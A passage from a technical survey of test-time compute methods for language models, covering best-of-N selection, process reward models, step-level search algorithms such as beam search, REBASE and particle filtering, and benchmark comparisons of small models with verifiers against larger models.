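With 100 samples, the expected highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 gains half of that, 1.25 standard deviations, which is about what a perfect verifier gains with six samples. When N is very large, an imperfect verifier needs about N^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect verifier with N samples. This formula overestimates the number needed at practical sample counts. For matching six samples, it gives 6⁴, or 1,296, while the exact calculation gives about 100.

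Gao and colleagues had described a version of this model in which the score is true quality plus independent noise. They noted that this version cannot explain a decline in quality, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. Quality can fall only if the verifier's errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a decline in a small experiment. The candidates were short programs built from six arithmetic operations, and quality was the share of eight test cases a program got right. A single candidate averaged 0.079, and choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised this to 0.831. When a simple learned verifier made the choice using only each program's length and the operations it contained, quality peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. In a larger set of about 10 billion possible programs, quality under a learned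 verifier levelled off instead of falling.

The correlation also predicted results poorly outside the bell-curve model. In the larger set of programs, a verifier with ρ of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's result at 4,096 candidates. Language models judging real code had a ρ of only 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of a perfect verifier's result at 32 candidates. Ordinary correlation measures how close the relationship between scores and quality is to a straight line, while best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. When the researchers calculated the correlation from rankings instead, their predictions for the judges had a median error of 4.1%.

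### Why rare errors matter, and a correction

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a guarantee for best-of-N that explains both the rise and the possible fall. Let p be the generator's success rate on a problem and ε² the mean squared error of the reward model's scores on the generator's solutions. For right-or-wrong answers, the expected shortfall from a perfect result is at most about:

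exp(−pN) + ε√N

Constants are left out here. The term exp(−pN) is roughly the chance that none of the N solutions is correct, and it shrinks as N grows. The term ε√N is the damage the reward model's errors can do, and it grows with N.

The average error can be small even when the errors on rare solutions are large, so the damage can grow with N. If the generator writes a wrong solution once in N attempts, scoring it too high by e adds only e²/N to the mean squared error. The overall error can therefore stay at ε² even if e is as large as ε√N. With N samples, such a solution is likely to turn up, and best-of-N will then select it.

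This puts a weak generator at a disadvantage. A generator with a quarter of the success rate needs about four times as many samples to find a correct solution, which doubles the possible damage from errors. The guarantee describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues proved only that some reward models cause losses that grow this way.

Their correction, InferenceTimePessimism, draws solutions one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold calculated from a sample of scores. It therefore does not always submit the highest-scoring solution. The setting β limits how much more likely any solution can become than it was under the generator, so one rare solution with an inflated score cannot dominate. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

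The group tested both methods with up to 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, corrected | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
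| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among 8,192 solutions to GSM8K problems was worse than taking one at random. The correction removed this loss but made almost no difference with Llama-RM. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The group also reports results for the best β in each case, which a user would have to find by testing. A better reward model improved accuracy far more than a better selection rule did.

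The amount of training data limits how much a reward model can help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70B model defining true quality and reward models of 0.6B to 4B. The experiments varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 responses. The peak gain across sample sizes grew roughly with √(log M), as the paper's theory predicts. Under that law, doubling the peak gain requires raising M to the fourth power. For the 0.6B reward model, growth with log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The training data compared whole responses and did not label individual steps.

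### Rules that combine votes and scores

Several recent methods combine votes with scores, because voting protects against a single inflated score and scoring protects against a popular mistake. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) keeps only the answers that occur often, then ranks them by score. In the eight-sample example, requiring at least two solutions per answer would remove C and leave A with the highest score.

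*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) keeps the weighted vote but adjusts the weights using questions with known answers, 100 of them in its MATH-500 experiments. Without this adjustment, a solution with a raw score of 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a vote even if solutions with that score are almost never correct.

Fadeeva and colleagues introduced Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, which uses the scores before the vote. The generator proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α. V is the PRM's estimate that the step is correct, and Q is a second model's estimate of the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, the system accepts the step 72% of the time with α = 1 but only 4% of the time with α = 10. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with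 higher estimates. It builds five solutions this way and takes a plain majority vote.

With α = 1 and accurate estimates, this vote has the same limit as an ordinary weighted vote, because guided sampling produces high-scoring solutions more often, which has the same effect as giving each one more weight. The results with a 1.5B generator and a 7B PRM are consistent with this.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of five benchmarks |
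|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.6% | 33.6% | 47.9% |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 76.5% | 38.7% | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 80.5% | 43.6% | 59.4% |
| Guided sampling, α = 1 | 80.1% | 43.3% | 59.5% |
| Guided sampling, α = 10 | 81.1% | 45.0% | 63.1% |

The improvement came from raising α, and most of it was on science, commonsense and logic questions rather than mathematics. At α = 10, the method generated about as many tokens as the 25-solution votes. The weighted vote in this comparison used unmodified scores, equivalent to α = 1, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from guiding the generator and how much from relying more heavily on the scores.

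## Using the verifier to steer each step

Choosing among finished solutions works only if at least one is correct, and a small model may rarely produce a correct solution to a long problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right 60% of the time. All ten are right in 0.6% of attempts, so four attempts produce at least one correct solution 2.4% of the time. Now suppose the generator writes the same forty steps as four versions of each step, and an oracle picks a correct version, if there is one, before the generator moves on. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%, and the whole solution succeeds 77% of the time.

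A PRM can replace the oracle because it scores unfinished solutions, but its errors accumulate over the steps. If it picks a correct version 90% of the time when one is available, the success rate falls to 27%, and at 80% it falls to 8%. Most search algorithms limit this damage by keeping several partial solutions at once, and they differ in how they decide which ones to continue.

### The search algorithms

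Beam search is the most common starting point. The version that Snell and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. The generator writes N versions of the first step. A step usually ends at a line break.
2. The PRM scores each version.
3. The system keeps the N/M versions with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The generator writes M different next steps for each version kept, which brings the total back to N.

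The system repeats the last three operations until the solutions are complete or it has run 40 rounds, and then takes a weighted vote. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four partial solutions in each round and continues each in four ways.

In lookahead search, the generator continues from each candidate step for up to k more steps at temperature 0, and the candidate receives the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. This multiplies the compute by k + 1, so with k = 3, a search with 16 candidates uses as much compute as generating 64 ordinary solutions.

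Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from board-game programs, uses even more computation to evaluate partial solutions. Wu and colleagues note that it often needs dozens of times as many tokens as simpler methods. In their tests on MATH, it did worse than ordinary sampling at every computing budget. It also left many solutions unfinished, so there were fewer answers to count in the vote.

In beam search, all the surviving partial solutions can descend from the same first step. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), introduced in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), prevents this by dividing a budget of N candidates per step among N/M separate trees. In each tree, the generator writes M candidate steps, and only the one the verifier scores highest continues. With N = 16 and M = 4, the search produces four solutions, one from each tree, even if some trees score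 lower than others.

REBASE, or reward balanced search, is the method of Wu and colleagues. Beam search gives every surviving partial solution the same number of continuations, while REBASE gives more to those with higher scores. If there are B continuations to hand out and partial solution j has the PRM score R_j, it receives:

W_j = Round(B × exp(R_j/T) / Σ exp(R_k/T))

The sum is over all partial solutions, and the temperature T controls how much the scores matter. Suppose three partial solutions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, with B = 16 and T = 0.2. The exponentials are 90.0, 33.1 and 4.5, so the shares are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, and the three receive 11, 4 and 1 continuations. With T = 0.05, the first would receive all 16. Each time a solution finishes, B falls by one, so the search ends with a fixed number of solutions to vote on.

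Particle filtering makes a similar allocation at random. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applied this older statistical method to language models guided by a PRM. The method keeps N partial solutions, called particles. After each step, it draws N new ones from among them, with repeats allowed, and higher-scoring particles are more likely to be drawn. If the chances were the three shares above, 16 draws would include the weakest particle 44% of the time, whereas a beam search that kept only the best two would always discard it. Puri and colleagues argue that random selection suits an imperfect PRM because a partial solution with a mistakenly low score can still survive.

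### Where search helps and where it backfires

Snell and colleagues compared the first two algorithms with best-of-N on the 500 held-out MATH problems, using a weighted vote in every case. The generator was Google's PaLM 2-S*, and they trained the PRM on its rollouts. They had first tried a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-N could easily exploit it, probably because the solutions in that dataset came from a different model.

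Beam search was the most accurate method with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it eventually fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods with the same budget, so its better-informed scores did not make up for the smaller number of candidates.

The results also depended on question difficulty. The group sorted the questions into fifths by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts, and tested budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. On the easiest two fifths, beam search became less accurate as the budget increased, but best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made meaningful progress on the hardest fifth, where the generator rarely produced partial solutions worth pursuing.

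The decline on easy questions is a form of over-optimisation. The generator already solves most of them, so steering can add little, but every round of search is another chance for the PRM to score a flawed step above a sound one. Snell and colleagues found that some searches ended in repetitive steps with almost no new information, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. A step that repeats earlier work introduces no new mistake, so a PRM may give it a high score even though it makes no progress.

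These patterns suggest choosing the method to suit the question. When the group picked the best method for each level of difficulty, it achieved nearly the same accuracy with 16 solutions as best-of-N did with 64. However, the comparison did not count the 2,048 samples used to estimate each question's difficulty.

Hugging Face repeated the experiment with open models and found a larger advantage for beam search. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, beam search with 4 solutions was as accurate as best-of-N with 16, and with 16 solutions it matched best-of-N with 256. Beam search still did worse than best-of-N on the easier problems, especially with large budgets. One reason, visible in the search trees, was that a single high-scoring step could take over the whole tree, leaving only variations on one line of reasoning. DVTS, which was designed to prevent this, did better than beam search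 at large budgets and worse at small ones.

Wu and colleagues found that REBASE did about as well as ordinary sampling on MATH problems of levels 1 and 2, but clearly better on the harder problems of levels 3 to 5. It also levelled off at a higher accuracy on MATH. They suggest this is because it produces correct answers more often.

### Correct partial solutions that the verifier discards

Search can also reduce coverage. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling using two 7B generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The verifiers were a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data and an outcome value model, which learns only from final answers but estimates a partial solution's chance of reaching the correct answer. The table shows coverage with search minus coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage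 points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

| Verifier and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search won at every level when each method produced one solution and lost at every level when each produced 32. The comparison favors search because it matches the number of finished solutions and not the computation, and beam search wrote eight candidates at every step for each solution it kept. At equal computation, search's advantage with one solution would be smaller and its deficit with 32 would be larger.

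To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the verifier had at some step discarded every valid partial solution the generator produced. This happened most often when few of the candidates were valid. The test is lenient. On MATH, one lucky completion out of 16 was enough, so some of the discarded partial solutions may have contained mistakes.

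The problem was worse on unfamiliar material. With 32 solutions, the outcome value model's deficit on Level 5 problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the group left those problems out of training.

The study measured coverage, not selected accuracy, so its results apply most directly to tasks such as formal proof, where a checker can identify any correct solution. The experiments by Snell and colleagues are more relevant to ordinary mathematics problems because they measured the accuracy of submitted answers. In those experiments, search had a much smaller disadvantage at large budgets.

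Relying less on the verifier's scores made valid partial solutions more likely to survive selection. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues drew candidates at random, favouring those with high scores. The share of selection rounds in which a valid partial solution survived rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the problems and the temperature of the draw. Particle filtering uses the same kind of draw.

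### Particle filtering with small generators

Puri and colleagues tested particle filtering on four small generators, each with a budget of 64 solutions and the same verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Generator | One attempt | Weighted vote | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
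| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

With one attempt, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 65.7%, GPT-4o 76.2% and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct 82.0%. With particle filtering, the 8B Llama model beat the 70B one, and the 1.5B Qwen model beat the 72B one. The 7B Qwen model matched o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, at 87.0%. None of the larger models used a verifier, while the 1B and 1.5B generators depended on a PRM several times their size.

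The results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 were less favourable. The 1.5B Qwen model with particle filtering solved seven, compared with four for GPT-4o, nine for the 72B Qwen model and twelve for o1-preview. The 8B and 70B Llama models tied at five. Steering helped the general-purpose generators more than the mathematical ones. On MATH-500, it added 33 points for the 1B Llama model but only 7 for the 7B Qwen model, which was already strong.

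Particle filtering also needed fewer solutions than DVTS to reach the same accuracy. It needed 8, while DVTS needed 32 with the 1B Llama generator and 128 with the 8B generator. The study did not test ordinary beam search, partly because the available implementation was slow.

A later study from an overlapping team, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025), compared beam search with particle filtering on random sets of 128 problems from each benchmark. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, beam search solved 80 problems and particle filtering solved 77. With the 7B version, particle filtering solved 90 and beam search solved 85. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence.

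The same study describes how particle filtering fails. The PRM often overestimated partial solutions' chance of success, even early on, when there was little to judge. A few particles then received most of the draws, and the rest disappeared. The group measured this loss of variety with the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where w is each particle's share of the draws. Three particles have an effective sample size of 3 if their shares are equal, but only 1.8 with the shares from the REBASE example.

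Giannone and colleagues tried two remedies. The first evens out the particles' chances of selection if the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or lower during the first half of a solution. In the second, which is an optional addition, the generator writes one trial step from each particle, and the system adjusts that particle's chance by the step's score and then discards the step. The first remedy alone raised the number of MATH-500 problems solved from 77 to 85 for the 1.5B generator, but only from 90 to 91 for the 7B generator.

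### How often to check

Line breaks are convenient places to score a solution but may not mark the end of a meaningful step. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that more than half of a small PRM's scores changed by less than 1% of the score range over two steps. They built a search that checks solutions every g steps, where g is adjustable. After each check, the generator extends every surviving solution by g − 1 steps without branching, then writes several versions of the next step for the PRM to compare. This is beam search when g = 1 and best-of-N when g equals the length of the solution.

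Longer intervals save computation because the generator produces fewer steps and the PRM scores fewer candidates. If solutions have 12 steps, four candidates survive each check, and each survivor branches into four, then with g = 1 the generator produces 192 steps and the PRM scores 192 candidates. With g = 3, those numbers fall to 96 steps and 64 candidates.

The best interval between checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 1.5B PRM reached about 88% on MATH-500 with g = 3, using a quarter of the computation it needed to reach about 87.5% with g = 1. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a 7B PRM did best with g = 2 and got worse with g = 4. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no specialized math training, did best with a check at every step (g = 1). Small general-purpose generators, which have the most to gain from steering, may therefore also need the most frequent checks.

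This pattern did not hold on AIME, where less frequent checks tended to work better for all three pairs at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRM may be less reliable on these harder problems, or that wider exploration matters more. Checking every two steps with a 7B PRM gave higher accuracy than checking every step with a 1.5B PRM when the budget was large, but lower accuracy when it was small.

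*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on software agents, provides even stronger evidence for checking rarely. Its trained verifier decides when an agent should stop and consider alternative actions. When the agent did this at only 0.47% of steps, it resolved 72.28% of issues and cost 2% more than without verification. Checking every step lowered the resolution rate to 67.16%. The paper suggests that training mainly taught the verifier to recognise when alternatives would help, and did less to improve its ranking of them.

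Frequent checks can still work if the verifier ranks actions well. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model chose among candidate actions at each step of customer-service and command-line tasks. Success rates rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from one to nine.

### Predicting where more search will help

A PRM score says how promising a partial solution looks, but not how much it would gain from many more attempts. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, estimate this gain directly. Their system writes several openings of 100 tokens each, completes every opening a number of times, and scores the finished solutions with an ORM. It then fits a bell curve to the highest scores from each opening and predicts the best score that N completions would produce:

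predicted best score = μ + σ × E(N)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the fitted curve, and E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. Suppose one opening has μ = 5 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 4 and σ = 2. The first has the better average. But E(100) is about 2.5, so with 100 completions the predicted best score is 7.5 for the first opening and 9 for the second. The system would spend the rest of its budget on the second opening.

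The forecast takes roughly half of a 1,000-completion budget, because the group's schedule tests about eight openings with 66 completions each. The method still scored higher than best-of-N at the same budget. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on AIME 2024, its best scores over the 30 problems added up to 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N. These totals are scores from the ORM that guided the search, not counts of correct answers, so they do not show that the method solves more problems.

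When a reliable check exists but takes a lot of time or compute, such as a long set of software tests, the system must decide whether to check an existing candidate or generate another. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) counts the resources used to generate and score a candidate separately from those used to check it. After each result, the system updates its estimate of how likely candidates with a given score are to pass, then makes this choice again.

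## What the benchmark comparisons found

Four studies supply most of the evidence that a small generator with a PRM can match a larger model. Three first appeared in 2024 and one in February 2025. All four used the 500 held-out MATH problems, but they differ in how much computation the small model could use and whether the larger model also had a verifier.

### Training a larger model or sampling from a smaller one

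Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer should use a fixed amount of computation to pretrain a larger model or to generate more attempts from a smaller one. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D_pre tokens takes about X = 6 × N × D_pre FLOPs. Generating D_inf tokens of answers over the model's lifetime takes about 2 × N × D_inf FLOPs. They doubled the inference estimate to cover the verifier, so Y = 4 × N × D_inf.

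A model M times larger needs M(X + Y) in total. If the smaller model is to use the same total, it can multiply its inference computation by a factor k:

X + kY = M(X + Y)

k = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

X/Y equals 1.5 × D_pre/D_inf. With R for the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, D_inf/D_pre, this becomes:

k = M + 1.5(M − 1)/R

The group compared models that differed in size by a factor of about 14, at three values of R. The middle column below shows what each value would mean for a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens.

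| R | Tokens written over the model's lifetime | k for M = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 trillion | 258 |
| 0.4 | 4 trillion | 63 |
| 11 | 110 trillion | 16 |

Pretraining a small model instead of a large one saves enough computation for hundreds of attempts at each question if the model answers few questions, but fewer attempts if it answers many. When both models already exist, choosing the smaller one saves no pretraining computation, so the number of attempts per question, k, falls to the ratio of the models' sizes, M, which is 14.

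The formula slightly favors the small model because it counts a verifier's computation for the larger model, which does not use one. Without that computation, the first term is M/2 and k is about 9 at R = 11. The calculation also assumes that both models train on the same number of tokens. A developer could instead split the extra computation between parameters and data, which might make the larger model stronger.

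The generator was again PaLM 2-S*, whose size Google has not disclosed. The group fine-tuned the same model to make the PRM, using 16 solutions to each training question and 16 rollouts from each step. For each level of difficulty, the system used either best-of-N or beam search, depending on which had done better on validation questions, and then took a weighted vote. The larger model gave one answer at temperature 0.

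Snell and colleagues also tested revisions. They fine-tuned the generator on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, so that it could improve on its earlier attempts. But the fine-tuned model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the attempts.

The paper's summary chart covers three difficulty levels at each of the three values of R. The table shows the small model's accuracy relative to the larger model's for three of these nine combinations.

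| Questions | R | PRM search | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.08 | +19.1% | +21.6% |
| Medium | 0.4 | −35.6% | +3.5% |
| Hard | 11 | −52.9% | −37.2% |

PRM search had only one clear win in the nine combinations, on questions that were easy for the small model, at the lowest R. It was about 2% ahead in two others, level in one and behind in five. Revisions were ahead in six. According to the paper's abstract, test-time computation can outperform a model 14 times larger on questions where the small model already has some success. Much of the support for that claim comes from revisions, and the evidence for a small generator with a PRM is narrower.

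When the group replaced the PRM with a plain majority vote, the small model generally did worse than the larger one. When they instead kept the PRM but replaced a random 20% of its scores p with 1 − p, the small model could still beat the larger one on easy and medium questions at low R, so a moderately worse PRM would not have reversed the result everywhere.

### A 7B and a 34B generator with the same PRM

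Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two open mathematics models, Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B, on the same data and scored both models' solutions with the same 34B process reward model (PRM). The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a weighted vote. The comparison matches the FLOPs used to generate solutions and excludes those used by the PRM.

| Generator | Method | Solutions | FLOPs per question | Accuracy |
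|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | Ordinary sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10^14 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Ordinary sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10^14 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 8 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 42.9% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10^14 | 49.2% |

With REBASE, the 7B model sampling 32 solutions used nearly the same computation as the 34B model sampling 8, and scored 3.9 percentage points higher. Its lead was smaller under other selection rules, at 2.2 points with a majority vote and 0.5 with best-of-N. On GSM8K, the two models were almost level with weighted voting, at 87.3% for the 7B model and 86.9% for the 34B model.

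When both models drew 32 solutions, the 34B model did better than the 7B model but used almost five times the computation. The paper's abstract states that Llemma-7B with REBASE consistently outperforms Llemma-34B under every strategy tested, but this is true only when both models use the same amount of computation. With ordinary sampling, the 7B model led up to about 128 solutions. Its accuracy then levelled off, and the larger model overtook it.

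Wu and colleagues saw the same crossover on GSM8K with Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Small models were best with small budgets and larger ones with large budgets. They fitted this relation between the computing budget C and the best model size N:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 × log₁₀ N + 2.03

By this formula, the best model size grows tenfold when the budget grows about 15-fold. Generation compute is proportional to model size times the number of tokens, so the number of tokens grows only about 1.5-fold. Most of a larger budget should therefore go into a larger generator rather than more samples. The fit covers one family of weak models on one easy benchmark, so the exponent may not hold elsewhere.

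### Llama models from 1B to 405B

The two remaining studies used publicly downloadable models and compared ones that differed much more in size. Hugging Face started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose published single-attempt score on MATH was 30.6%. Using beam search with 32 solutions per problem, the 1B model matched a single attempt by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. Using best-of-N with 256 solutions per problem, it still fell short of the 8B model.

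Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model about 23 times larger. For each level of difficulty and budget, Hugging Face used the search method that was most accurate at that level. It apparently chose the methods using the same problems that produced the final score, which would make the score somewhat too high. Snell and colleagues avoided this by choosing methods on separate questions.

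The PRM was an 8B model from RLHFlow, according to a passage from the post quoted on Hacker News. The 1B generator and its PRM together were therefore slightly larger than the 8B model they matched. Another commenter there objected that the 3B model had barely beaten the 70B model, and only with 256 solutions. The commenter estimated that this took 256 × (3 + 8)/70, or about 40 times, the computation of the 70B model's single attempt.

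Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to a 405B-parameter model. They tested generators of 0.5B to 72B parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with seven process reward models and three methods: best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search. Most budgets ranged from 4 to 256 solutions.

| Model | Attempts | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Up to 256 | 66.2% | 16.7% |
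| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Up to 256 | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Up to 256 | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1 | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 1 | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 74.6% | 9.3% |

On MATH-500, the 3B model's lead over the 405B model amounts to 21 problems. On AIME it amounts to two, nine solved against seven.

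The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that a 1B model can surpass a 405B model, is weaker. With 512 solutions, the 1B model led by four problems on MATH-500. A score near 72% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a lead of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. On AIME, the 1B model solved three problems with the same budget, and the 405B model solved seven. The 1B model had solved five with a smaller budget. That difference is too small to establish a decline, but there is no sign that more attempts helped. Liu and colleagues also used a 32B model to extract the 1B model's final answers, because some solutions did not give the answer in the required format.

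The paper does not name the PRM behind these headline scores, and its appendix shows the results for each PRM only as charts. The best score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 91.0%, used the 72B PRM, so the 3B Llama model may have used it too. If it did, the winning system had 75 billion parameters, and the 405B model was about five times its size, not 135 times.

The paper also gives two different scores for each of two models. The 3B Llama model scores 75.6% on MATH-500 in the comparison with larger models and 78.2% in a summary of all the generators. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the figures are 81.8% and 85.6%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the differences. Either of the 3B model's scores would put it ahead of the 405B model.

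### How the result depends on the PRM

The small models' results in this study varied widely with the verifier. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct searched with the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose significantly with the budget. Search did poorly with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, sometimes worse than majority voting, which uses no verifier. Best-of-N, which uses the PRM only to score finished solutions, usually did better than search with those two PRMs.

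Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The answer is 2,220. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct searched for a solution with each of two RLHFlow PRMs. With the first, it multiplied 220 by 3 and answered 660, which contains a 6, but the PRM scored the step that produced 660 at 0.87. With the second, it tried and rejected several numbers before reaching 2,220, and used 2,419 tokens, compared with 890 with the first.

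The two PRMs had the same base model but were trained on solutions from different generators, which averaged 237 tokens for one PRM and 333 for the other. The PRM trained on shorter solutions tended to steer the search towards shorter solutions. Across the study, search with the other PRM used nearly twice as many tokens at the same nominal budget.

Other printed cases include correct work scored too low and incorrect work scored too high. One PRM gave 0.53 to a correct step in simplifying √242. Another solution mixed up two sides of a right triangle and got a length of 10 instead of √51. The PRM gave the mistaken step 0.90 and the final answer 0.99.

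PRMs that were better at finding errors generally led to more accurate answers. Liu and colleagues fitted accuracy on MATH as 7.66 × log(X) + 44.31, where X is the PRM's score on a test of judging steps. If the logarithm is natural, doubling X corresponds to a gain of about 5.3 percentage points. The fit is a correlation among a few PRMs that also differ in size and training data, so it does not isolate the effect of judging steps better.

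The rule for choosing the final answer mattered for some PRMs and not for others. With Skywork-PRM-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 83.0% to 87.0%. The lowest accuracy came from choosing the solution whose lowest step score was highest, and the highest came from a vote weighted by the score of each solution's last step. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every rule gave between 87.4% and 87.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this stability to the judge model that helped filter the Qwen PRM's training labels, which made its high scores more trustworthy.

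A plain majority vote was within 0.2 points of the best selection rule for both PRMs. Majority voting ignores the PRM's scores, yet its accuracy differed between the two PRMs (86.8% and 87.6%), probably because each PRM had already guided the search that produced the solutions. If so, the PRMs contributed mostly during the search, and the final selection could add little. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* cites other recent benchmarks on which majority voting sometimes beats selection by a PRM.

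The best method also depended on problem difficulty and generator size. Snell and colleagues had sorted questions into fifths by difficulty, but Liu and colleagues used fixed boundaries because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, and fifths would label some of those problems moderately hard. They called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least 50% of its attempts, medium if it did so in 10% to 50%, and hard if it did so in less than 10%.

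| Generator size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Small generators gained most from having a verifier check each step. The 72B generator gained less because it could usually complete a sound solution without those checks. On AIME, coverage rose strongly with the budget for both 7B and 8B generators, but selected accuracy rose only moderately because the generators produced correct answers that the PRMs failed to select.

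### The four comparisons in one table

The table lists one or two main results from each study, all on MATH problems. In every row but the second, the larger model had a single attempt and no verifier.

| Generator | Verifier | Larger model | Solutions by the small model | Selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S* | PRM fine-tuned from the same model | About 14 times larger | About 16, 63 or 258 | Best-of-N or beam search, then weighted vote | From 19.1% better to 52.9% worse, in relative terms |
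| Llemma-7B | 34B PRM | Llemma-34B, with 8 solutions and the same PRM | 32 | REBASE, then weighted vote | 46.8% against 42.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8B PRM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | Beam search, then PRM ranking | About equal |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8B PRM | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Up to 256 | Search method chosen by difficulty, then PRM ranking | Slightly ahead |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | PRM not named, 1.5B to 72B | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Up to 256 | Method chosen for each generator | 75.6% against 71.4% |
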